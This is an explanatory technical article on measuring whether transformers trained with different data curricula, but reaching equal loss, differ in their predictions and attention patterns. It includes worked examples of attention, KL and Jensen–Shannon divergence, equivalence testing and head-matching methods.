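# Do training curricula leave different attention patterns in models with the same final loss?

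## What is being compared, and why is equal loss not enough?

A training curriculum is a plan for the order of a model's training data, or for how the mixture of data changes during training. Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, can be trained with different curricula and reach the same loss, the usual measure of how well they predict text. Equal loss does not establish that two models reach their predictions in the same way, or that their attention patterns agree. An attention pattern is a table of weights that sets how much each position in a text draws on the positions available to it.

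### Next-token prediction and loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that define it, in small steps that raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.693 (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms), a probability of 0.25 costs 1.386, and complete certainty in the right token would cost nothing. The loss of the model is the average over all N tokens of some body of text:

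L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Loss depends on the text it is measured on as well as the formula. Training loss is measured on text the model has learned from, and validation loss on text the developers held back. A model can get a low training loss by memorising. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues, 2026), some of the small transformers did well on their training sequences but poorly on new ones of the same kind.

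### How an attention head works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. A transformer has a vector for each position in the text, a list of numbers that initially encodes the token at that position. Attention heads move information between positions.

A head multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update one position, it computes a raw score for each visible position by taking the dot product of the first position's query with the visible position's key (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add the products). The head divides these scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large and would push nearly all the weight onto one position. A function called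 softmax then raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Finally, the head uses these weights to average the value vectors.

Take the text "the cat sat" and a head with d = 4, so √d = 2. Suppose the query at "sat" is (1, 2, 0, 1).

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ 2 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (1, 0) |
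| cat | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (0, 1) |
| sat | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The weighted average of the values is (0.335, 0.755), most of which comes from "cat". The three weights form the last row of the attention pattern. The row for "the" is (1, 0, 0) because a language model must not have access to the tokens it has to predict. A mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, so their weights become zero. The calculation for all positions at once is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V are matrices of the stacked queries, keys and values. Each new text produces a new pattern, so comparing the patterns of two models requires running both on the same inputs.

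The attention pattern is also only half of what a head does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that where a head reads from is separable from what it moves. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while the value and output matrices determine what arrives, so two heads with identical patterns can carry different information.

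Each layer contains several heads that work in parallel and a feed-forward block, a small network that processes each position separately. The original design had six layers with eight heads each. Every head and every block adds its output to a running sum at each position, a vector that Elhage and colleagues named the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix and another softmax turn this vector into next-token probabilities.

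Heads in different layers can combine. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that continues repeated text. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", one head copies information about each token into the next position. A head in a later layer uses that information to attend to "sat", the token that followed "cat" the first time, and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. A circuit is a set of components like these, together with the connections between them.

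### Runs, seeds and curricula

A run is one complete training of one model. A number called the random seed determines the random starting values of the parameters and, usually, the random order of the data. The two can have separate seeds. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) combined five seeds for the starting values with three for the data order. Researchers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at chosen moments of a run, to follow how a structure forms.

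Training data usually come in random order, so the mixture stays roughly constant throughout. In a curriculum, the order is planned. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) introduced the term to machine learning in *Curriculum Learning*, and traced the idea of starting small back at least to work by Jeffrey Elman in 1993. In one of their experiments, a network learned to classify shapes, seeing squares, circles and equilateral triangles first and general rectangles, ellipses and triangles later. It made the fewest errors when the easy shapes took up the first half of the training time. Bengio and colleagues suspected that the networks trained with and without the curriculum had settled into different solutions, but the networks' final errors also differed, so the experiment did not compare them at equal loss.

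Bengio and colleagues' formal definition of a curriculum is narrower than present usage. Let P(z) be the target distribution of examples z, and let λ run from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. At stage λ, each example has a weight W(z) between 0 and 1, and the model trains on examples in proportion to W(z)P(z). The sequence is a curriculum if the diversity of the examples, measured as entropy, keeps rising, no example's weight ever falls, and all weights are 1 at the end. These conditions do not involve difficulty, although easy-to-hard order is the classic case and the one they had in mind.

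Strict easy-to-hard sorting breaks them, because the easy examples never come back. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) sorted a fixed set of text samples by measures such as word frequency and compared the result with a random shuffle of the same samples. Sorting by word frequency also moved programming material towards the start and general web pages towards the end, so an effect of that order could come from the subject matter rather than the difficulty.

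Other curricula change the mixture gradually and on purpose. Bruijns and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks, copying the first symbol of a string and copying the last. The proportions moved from 90:10 to 50:50 over training, while the comparison runs stayed at 50:50. This kind of curriculum doesn't require one task to be easier than the other. Developers of large models also change the mixture, but in stages. Elgaar and Amiri cite Llama 3, whose developers changed the data mix during the run, and OLMo 2, which had a long first stage and then a shorter one with a larger share of high-quality sources.

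An in-context curriculum is contained within each training sequence instead of spread over the training run. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, built sequences that begin with examples of two simple functions, aˣ and bˣ, and end with examples of their combination, b to the power aˣ (all in arithmetic modulo a prime, usually 59). The comparison models learned from the same kinds of examples with the same emphasis on each, and differed only in that each of their training sequences held a single kind.

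### One training set, two rules

Strings of brackets give a simple example of how much models with equal loss can differ. Suppose a model must label each string True or False. Under a counting rule, the answer is True if the string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. A nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

| String | Opening, closing | Counting rule | Nesting rule | In the training data? |
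|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 3, 3 | True | True | yes |
| `((()` | 3, 1 | False | False | yes |
| `())(` | 2, 2 | True | False | no |
| `))((` | 2, 2 | True | False | no |

If every training string satisfies both rules or neither, a model that counts and a model that checks the nesting can give the same answers with the same confidence, and so have equal losses. Their computations still differ. A model can count with a single head that, at the end of the string, spreads its weight evenly over all the brackets. If each opening bracket has a value of +1 and each closing one a value of −1, the average is zero exactly when the numbers match. A nesting check needs the balance at every position. One way to do it is for a head in the first layer to take the same flat average up to each position, and for a head in a later layer to put most of its weight on any position where the balance is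 negative. The final attention rows would then be flat in the counting model and sharply uneven in the nesting model.

Strings on which the two rules agree are in-distribution here, meaning that they resemble the training data even when a string is new. The last two strings in the table are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they differ from the training data in a specified way, here by having equal numbers and faulty nesting. Li and colleagues trained 270 small True/False classifiers on data of this design. All the models were at least 99 per cent accurate on in-distribution strings, but they disagreed widely on the OOD ones.

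### Three cases behind one number

Two models with equal loss can stand in any of three relations.

- Same loss, different predictions: the models disagree on the very text that gave the equal loss. If one model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 twice, and another gives it 0.8 once and 0.3125 once, both average 0.693. Olsson and colleagues avoided this blind spot by recording the log-probabilities of 10,000 separate tokens for each checkpoint.
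- Same predictions on familiar data, different ones elsewhere: this is the case of the counting model and the nesting model. Fresh validation data from the usual source will not reveal it, however much there is.
- Same predictions everywhere, different internals: the models give the same output for every possible input and still hold different numbers inside, or take different steps.

Models can differ internally without behaving differently. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, leaves behaviour unchanged. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes a more limited change of the same type, which shifts scale between the last normalisation step and the matrix that produces the output. The paper also warns against assuming that separately trained models with similar losses differ only in that scale. Its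 runs were as much as 2.079 nats apart early in training and ended with similar losses.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that, even for two-layer transformers on bracket languages, too many different attention patterns are compatible with good performance for the patterns alone to reveal what the model computes. A difference in attention patterns therefore doesn't by itself show that two models have learned different rules.

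Other internal differences have consequences. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in masked words, using the same kind of loss as above. They generated the text from known rules, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and they trained the models until they came very close to it. At that point, all the models predict nearly the true probabilities, and therefore nearly the same ones. Even so, probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a given piece of information from a model's hidden representations, did better on larger models and later checkpoints. The agreement between models covered only text like the training text. The experiments varied model size, training time and training method but not the order of the data, so they make an effect of order plausible without testing for one.

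Equal loss can mislead developers, who choose models by tests on familiar data and then use them on other data or train them further. Bruijns and colleagues found that models which pass the same test can respond differently to fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised set of data) depending on their curriculum. A model with a slightly worse loss can even do better after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) includes a group of three models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. The model with the lowest loss, 2.6088, did noticeably worse after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks than the other two, which had losses of 2.6208 and 2.7064.

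Loss is still a good guide to general ability. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that benchmark results plotted against validation loss fell on a single curve for models of several sizes, trained with several ways of stretching a limited supply of data. But a curve through models of different sizes covers a wide range of losses, and each of its points averages over whole benchmarks. Two runs at the same point could give different answers for every string like `))((` with little effect on their loss or benchmark scores.

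## When do two models have the same loss?

A model's loss is an average over tokens, so better predictions of some tokens can cancel out worse predictions of others. Suppose that half the tokens in a text are function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other half are names. If model A has an average loss of 1.0 on the function words and 3.0 on the names, and model B has 2.0 on both, then both models have a loss of 2.0 on the whole text.

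| | Function words | Names | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

On names, model A's loss of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of about 0.05 for the right token, and model B's loss of 2.0 to about 0.14, so model B is much better at predicting them. The tie also depends on how many of the tokens are names. If names made up 60 per cent of the tokens, model A's loss would rise to 2.2 and model B's would stay at 2.0.

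### Per-token losses and KL divergence

A per-token loss profile is the list of a model's losses on every token of a fixed text. Subtracting one profile from another shows which tokens the two models' losses differ on. In the example, the differences are −1 nat on function words and +1 nat on names. The mean difference is 0, so the models have the same overall loss, but the mean absolute difference is 1.0 nat per token.

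Better predictions on some tokens also offset worse predictions on others within a single training run. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel before and after the short early period in which induction heads form. The model became much better at the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs in the paragraph. It became worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

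Tokens can also be grouped by when a model learns them. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) tracked the loss on each example and clustered the curves that changed at similar times. For a model learning to add three-digit numbers, the clusters corresponded to digit positions. Because one example can depend on several skills, the paper also split each change in an example's loss into contributions from the different directions in which the parameters moved. Each contribution is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved. This revealed another skill, carrying a digit, which the ordinary loss curves had not separated. Two runs with different curricula could have equal average loss while only one had learned to carry.

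A loss profile covers only the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose there are three possible next tokens, and the first is correct. One model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Both have a loss of 0.693 here, but they disagree about the alternatives. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)]

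The sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. Here it equals 0.5 log 1 + 0.4 log 4 + 0.1 log 0.25, or about 0.416 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ, so researchers should report both or their average.

KL divergence also explains why two models with equal loss can make different predictions. Over a very long text, a model's loss equals the entropy of the text, which no model can remove, plus the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the model's. Two models with equal loss therefore have equal divergence from the true probabilities, but their predictions must match only if that divergence is zero.

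Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much predictions differ between seeds in Pythia, a family of open language models. They took five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and averaged the KL divergence between seeds over 4,662 tokens of held-out text. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, the seeds' predictions moved apart while their loss kept falling. At the larger sizes, the predictions then slowly became more similar again, but at the smallest size they ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions differed most on rare words and on content words, such as nouns and verbs. Fehlauer and colleagues preferred KL divergence to a correlation between loss profiles because the correlation can be nearly perfect even when one model is more confident than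 the other.

A KL value is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) found a KL divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte between 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in their seed. Between models of different sizes, it ranged from 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte. The entropy of the test texts was about 0.71 bits per byte. Their method uses only the log-probability that each model gives to each of 10,000 texts. The variance, across texts, of the difference between two models' log-probabilities is approximately twice the KL divergence.

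### The evaluation text

Training loss is a poor basis for comparing curricula because it is measured on whatever data the model is seeing at that moment. A run that ends on easy text will show a low training loss just because the text is easy. Training losses can also match while held-out losses differ, as happens when a small model memorises its training sequences. The comparison therefore needs the same held-out text for all runs and checkpoints.

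*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), a paper on low-precision arithmetic, has a good example of such a text. The text has 768 sequences with 6,291,456 tokens to predict, and every checkpoint processes the same tokenised sequences. The documents come from two sources in fixed proportions, with duplicates removed and the order shuffled. Before using the text for comparisons, the developers required a late checkpoint to beat an early one by more than five standard errors, calculated across sequences.

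The evaluation code also needs checking. Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, fine-tuned the same model with two independently written sets of training software. Both sets gave a held-out loss of 3.672389 before fine-tuning, and their losses differed by an average of 0.134 per cent over 42 later evaluations. A mismatch in text formatting had moved the held-out loss by 0.15 until they corrected it, far more than the arithmetic errors they found.

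Even when both models are evaluated on the same text, the choice of text can favour one curriculum, because a model tends to do better on text like the data it saw last. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) sorted documents by a quality score and measured loss on high-quality text. With a constant learning rate (the size of the training steps), the runs that moved from low quality to high did best. In the runs that moved from high to low, this loss rose during training, probably because the training data became less like the validation data. The gap might have been smaller on a held-out sample of the full mixture.

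*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports losses on web text and mathematics separately. At a constant learning rate, concentrating the mathematics at the end of training lowered the loss on mathematics and raised it on web text. Two runs that schedule the mathematics differently could therefore have the same loss on a mixture of the two sources but different losses on each, like models A and B above. Studies that match models on average loss should also report the loss on each source.

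Another check is to freeze the final model and measure its loss on its training batches in their original order. *Straight to Zero* (2025) did this for several learning-rate schedules. Models trained with a constant learning rate or a tenfold decay had overfitted to the last part of the data. A model whose learning rate decayed to zero had not, and its loss was lowest on batches from slightly before the final phase. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) treats this loss curve as a measure of how strongly the final model retains data from each point in training.

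### Learning-rate decay

In its simplest form, a training step is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜgₜ

Here θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η for the learning rate. Developers usually lower η towards the end because smaller steps reduce the random noise from training on small batches. Smaller steps also reduce what the model learns from late data. Luo and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.003 and a final rate of 0.00001, so the same gradient would move the parameters 300 times as far at the peak as at the end. Modern optimisers adjust the steps in more complicated ways, but the learning rate still largely determines the step size.

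Luo and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens. At a constant learning rate, ordering the data from lowest to highest quality gave a clearly lower validation loss than random order. The advantage shrank when the learning rate decayed, and became negligible as the decay lasted longer or reached a lower final rate.

Strong learning-rate decay makes it easier to get pairs of models with equal loss, but it also weakens the effect of the last part of the curriculum. If such a pair has similar attention patterns, that may be because the late data barely changed the parameters. Both runs need the same learning-rate schedule, but that doesn't remove the problem, because the schedule still gives more weight to different data in each run.

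*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* includes a case in which the learning rate schedule determined which data order worked better. A model with 630 million parameters was trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on about 21 billion more that included a fixed number of mathematics tokens. When the learning rate decayed throughout this second period, spreading the mathematics through the web text gave a lower final loss on mathematics than saving it all for the end, but the reverse was true at a constant rate. An experiment with one schedule therefore cannot establish the effect of a data order in general. The best remedy is to repeat at least part of the comparison with a constant or only slightly decaying rate.

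The schedule can also change a model without changing its loss much. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), runs with three different schedules ended at essentially the same validation loss. *Pre-Training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano et al., 2026) found that learning rate decay leads models to sharper minima, where small parameter changes raise the loss more, while training without decay keeps them in flatter ones. If two curricula come with different schedules, the schedule alone could explain an internal difference between the models.

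### Three ways of matching

The simplest method is to compare final checkpoints after equal compute, as Elgaar and Amiri did for sorted and shuffled text, with all other training settings fixed. This equalises training length and the final learning rate, but not the loss. If the curriculum gives a lower loss, its attention patterns may differ only because that model is further along in learning. Keeping only the pairs whose losses happen to match is also risky because it may pair an unusually good run from one group with an unusually bad run from the other.

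Another method is to take the first checkpoint of each run whose loss falls below a threshold. If the curriculum run reaches a loss of 2.5 at step 8,000 and the random-order run reaches it at step 10,000, the random-order model has had 2,000 more updates. The two checkpoints also have different learning rates if the learning rate decays during training. Schedules with a long constant phase make this mismatch worse. In the *Index SLM Technical Report*, the run with such a schedule stayed at a higher loss than the others, and its loss then dropped rapidly once decay began, so a threshold could select a checkpoint from the middle of that drop.

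Extra updates can change a model without lowering its loss, as in Liu and colleagues' later checkpoints. Kishino and colleagues observed that Pythia's weights kept drifting late in training while its predictions changed much less.

The parameter norm, a measure of the overall size of the model's weights, can differ too, and it directly affects attention. In the previous section's example, the head gave "the", "cat" and "sat" attention weights of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. Multiplying its query matrix by 1.5 multiplies every score by 1.5, which changes the attention weights to 0.175, 0.786 and 0.039. The pattern is sharper, but the ranking is the same. A difference in sharpness between models trained on two curricula could therefore come from a difference in norm.

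Interpolation reduces the error from widely spaced checkpoints. If the loss is 2.52 at one checkpoint and 2.48 at the next, a researcher can estimate a property of the attention patterns at a loss of 2.50 by measuring it at both checkpoints and taking the midpoint. This requires the property to change smoothly, an assumption that fails if a structure such as an induction head forms between the two checkpoints. Averaging the checkpoints' weights creates a new model, whose loss has to be measured because it need not be halfway between theirs. Luo and colleagues used weighted averages of the last six checkpoints as a replacement for learning-rate decay.

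| Method | What it holds equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Final checkpoint at equal compute | Training length, learning rate | Loss, parameter norm |
| First checkpoint below a threshold | Loss, approximately | Training length, learning rate, parameter norm |
| Interpolated measurements | Estimated loss | Training length, learning rate, parameter norm |

The random-order run can serve as its own control for training length. If its attention patterns at steps 8,000 and 10,000 differ as much as those of the two curricula do, the extra training may explain the whole difference between the curricula.

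### Setting a tolerance

No two runs have exactly the same loss, so a match needs a tolerance, δ. The spread in final loss across runs with different seeds helps set it. Suppose five random-order runs end at 2.493, 2.499, 2.500, 2.501 and 2.507, with a mean of 2.500 and a standard deviation of 0.005. A tolerance of 0.01, twice the standard deviation, would be reasonable if a gap of that size has little practical meaning. One way to judge this is to convert the gap into training time. If the loss is falling by 0.01 every 500 steps near the end, the tolerance allows a difference of about 500 steps. If losses vary so much across seeds that twice the standard deviation would correspond to a large part of the training run, δ should be smaller.

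A non-significant difference between the groups doesn't show that their losses match, because with few runs even a considerable difference can fail to reach significance. Comparing the gap with the range across seeds doesn't show it either. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (2026) reports such ranges over three seeds, with the caveat that the comparison is neither a significance test nor an equivalence test.

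An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the true difference is at least δ in one direction or the other, and the data have to rule this out. The standard procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one against a difference of −δ or lower and one against +δ or higher. At the 5 per cent level, the groups pass if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. For two groups of n runs with a common standard deviation s, the interval is

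difference ± t·s·√(2/n)

where t is 2.13 for three runs per group and 1.86 for five. Take an observed difference of 0.002, with s = 0.005 and δ = 0.01:

| Runs per group | Ordinary test | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Not significant | −0.007 to 0.011 | Not shown |
| 5 | Not significant | −0.004 to 0.008 | Yes |

The ordinary test gives the same result in both rows, but only the larger experiment supports a claim of equal mean loss. A longer evaluation text makes each measurement more precise but doesn't make up for too few runs. The test compares group averages, so a study that compares individual models should also check that each pair is within the tolerance.

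### A protocol

1. Before training, set aside held-out text in the proportions of the whole training mixture, tokenise it once, and keep enough from each source to report separate losses. Reserve a second sample for confirming matches.
2. Score one untrained model with every copy of the evaluation code, and correct any disagreement before going further.
3. Train at least five runs per data order, with the same samples, number of steps and learning-rate schedule. Use the same set of starting seeds for each order. Repeat some of the runs with little or no learning-rate decay.
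4. Choose δ from the spread of the random-order runs and from its equivalent in training steps. Do this before looking at any attention patterns.
5. Compare the final checkpoints first. Run the equivalence test on the overall loss, and report the difference for each source with its interval.
6. If the final losses are not equivalent, pick a target that all the runs reach. Take the first of three consecutive checkpoints below it, so that a brief dip does not count, and confirm the loss on the reserved text. Record the step, learning rate and parameter norm, and measure how much the random-order runs change over the same gap in steps.
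7. For the matched models, compute the mean absolute difference between loss profiles and the KL divergence in both directions. Compute the same figures for pairs of runs that differ only in their seed.
8. Describe the models as having matched predictions only if the divergence between curricula is no larger than the divergence between seeds, within a margin set in advance. Otherwise describe them as matched in loss alone, and treat the difference in predictions as a possible reason for any difference in attention.

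## How is the difference between two attention patterns measured?

Each row of an attention pattern contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, so it can be treated as a probability distribution over the positions the head can attend to. When two models process the same text, their rows refer to the same positions and can be compared using the usual distances between probability distributions. To compare whole models, a researcher also has to decide which heads correspond to each other, which texts to use, and how to average the results. These decisions can matter as much as the choice of distance.

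### Distances between rows

Take a head in one model that gives three tokens the weights p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), and a head in another model that gives them q = (0.40, 0.40, 0.20). Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pⱼ − qⱼ| = ½ (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) = 0.30

Total variation (TV) is the share of the weight that would have to move to turn p into q. It is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that put weight on entirely different tokens. It also limits how much a change in attention can alter a head's output. If no value vector is longer than M, switching from p to q moves the weighted average of the value vectors by at most 2 × TV × M, or 0.6M here. *DRAMA* (2026), a paper on speeding up language models that generate text in repeated passes, derives a similar limit for whole layers.

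The KL divergence, which the previous section applied to next-token predictions, works for attention rows too:

KL(p‖q) = 0.70 log(0.70/0.40) + 0.20 log(0.20/0.40) + 0.10 log(0.10/0.20) ≈ 0.184 nats

In the other direction it is about 0.192. KL(p‖q) becomes infinite if q is zero at any position where p is not, because the ratio p/q then divides by zero. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives every visible position some weight, but computers round very small weights to zero, and some models skip tokens on purpose. A single position where only q is zero makes the average over a whole set of texts infinite.

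The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each row with the midpoint between them, m = ½(p + q):

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Here m = (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). The two KL terms are 0.047 and 0.045, and the divergence is their average, about 0.046 nats. At every position, m is at least half of p and at least half of q, so no ratio inside the logarithms exceeds 2, and the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats. Swapping p and q doesn't change the divergence.

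*On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) shows that if a head drops some tokens and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the old and new rows depends only on the total weight of the dropped tokens. Dropping 10 per cent of the weight always gives about 0.036 nats, and dropping about 13 per cent gives the 0.046 found for p and q. *DRAMA* uses the inequality JS ≥ ½TV², which converts a published Jensen–Shannon value for a row into an upper limit on total variation. For a value of 0.046, the limit is about 0.30, almost exactly the total variation between p and q.

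Cosine similarity treats the rows as vectors and measures the angle between them:

cos(p, q) = Σ pⱼqⱼ / (‖p‖‖q‖) = 0.38 / (0.735 × 0.600) ≈ 0.86

The length ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Large weights dominate the result, and differences among small ones hardly affect it. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) joins all the rows of a pattern into one long vector and takes a single cosine. This gives sharply focused rows more influence, because a row with all its weight on one token has a squared length of 1, while a row spread evenly over 50 tokens has one of 0.02.

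The table also compares p with its reverse, (0.10, 0.20, 0.70), and with the row left after dropping its last token, (0.78, 0.22, 0).

| Measure | p and q | p and its reverse | p and p without its last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| KL divergence from p (nats) | 0.184 | 1.168 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.036 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

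### Summary statistics

A summary statistic describes a single pattern, so it allows a comparison of two models without lining up their rows. For a row with weights a₁, …, aₙ, the usual statistics are:

- Entropy, −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ. As *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains, it runs from 0, when one position has all the weight, to log n, when all n positions have equal weight.
- The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality best known from income statistics. With the weights sorted from smallest to largest, it equals (2/n) Σ j·aⱼ − (n + 1)/n. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) prefers it to entropy because it always lies between 0 and 1. Its highest possible value is 1 − 1/n, so it still depends somewhat on the length of the row.
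- The share of the weight within a window around the current position.
- Mean attention distance, the average number of positions between the current token and the tokens it draws on, with each distance multiplied by its weight.
- The weight on a named token, such as the previous token or the first token of the text.

Fu (2025), in *Can an Easy-to-Hard Curriculum Make Reasoning Emerge in Small Language Models?*, used the first four in a study of curricula for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with a window of two tokens on either side. If the three weights in the example belong to the current token (the last) and the two before it, the statistics are:

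| Statistic | p | q | Reverse of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0.802 | 1.055 | 0.802 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Share on the current and previous tokens | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Mean attention distance | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Weight on the first token | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Row p and its reverse have the same entropy and the same Gini coefficient, because neither statistic depends on which token gets which weight, but reversing p moves 60 per cent of the weight. Mean distance changes when p is reversed, but it can be the same for two very different patterns. For example, a head that attends only to the previous token has a mean distance of 1, and so does a head that splits its weight evenly between the current token and the one two places back, even though the total variation between them is 1, the maximum.

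Even the two measures of concentration, entropy and the Gini coefficient, can give conflicting results. Fu notes that this happens when a head shifts attention from one dominant token to several secondary ones. For example, the row (0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07) has an entropy of 0.745 and a Gini coefficient of 0.54, while (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0) has an entropy of 0.693 and a Gini coefficient of 0.50. The second row is therefore more concentrated by entropy but less concentrated by the Gini coefficient.

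Concentration and distance are also separate properties in real models. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) found that one head in layer 5 of GPT-2 attended far back but to very few tokens. It had the largest mean distance of any head, 14.2 tokens, and one of the lowest mean entropies, 0.41. Many heads in the first two layers had high entropy.

Describing a head by several numbers loses less information than describing it by one. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) studied a large version of BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. It described each of the model's 384 heads by 21 numbers based on how the head's attention weight was distributed over distance, then used a clustering algorithm to sort the heads into types. When the algorithm used random halves of the data, more than 95 per cent of the heads stayed in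 the same cluster.

If two models have different attention statistics on the same text, their attention patterns must differ. Different patterns can also produce equal statistics, so the only way to tell whether two patterns with equal statistics are the same is to compare their rows.

### Pairing the heads

A head's index within its layer doesn't indicate its function, because swapping two heads along with their weight matrices doesn't change the model's output. Two separately trained models can therefore have the same heads in a different order. Runs that start from the same seed may be an exception, because each head starts with the same weights in both runs and some could keep the same roles.

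Suppose that two models, A and B, have three heads each in a certain layer, with these similarities, averaged over many texts:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Comparing heads with the same number gives an average of 0.57. Best match pairs each head in A with the most similar head in B, even if another head is already paired with it. A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, and A3 with B2, for an average of 0.90. A one-to-one assignment uses each head only once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2, for an average of 0.70. The Hungarian algorithm finds such a pairing without trying every possibility, which is useful because a layer with 12 heads has 479,001,600 possible pairings.

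Nothing in A resembles B3, but the best-match average of 0.90 doesn't reflect this. Searching from B to A instead gives 0.95, 0.85 and 0.30, for an average of 0.70. Researchers who use best match should report the average in both directions.

One-to-one assignment has the opposite weakness, because it can make two models look very different when they only divide the same work among different numbers of heads. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) applied both methods to the units of image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting values. The two methods chose the same partner for most units, but where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. The paper suggests this could happen if one network devotes six units to human faces and the other devotes five, which would leave the sixth unit with an almost unrelated partner.

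The measure of similarity seems to matter less than the method of pairing heads. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) aligned the heads of two transformers with the Hungarian algorithm and got very similar results with four distances, including cosine distance, but worse results with spectral distance. *Learning Consistent Temporal Grounding between Related Tasks in Sports Coaching* (2026) paired heads with the same number, then measured the difference with KL divergence. Pairing by number makes sense there because the paper compares two uses of one model, but it would be arbitrary for separately trained models with different starting values.

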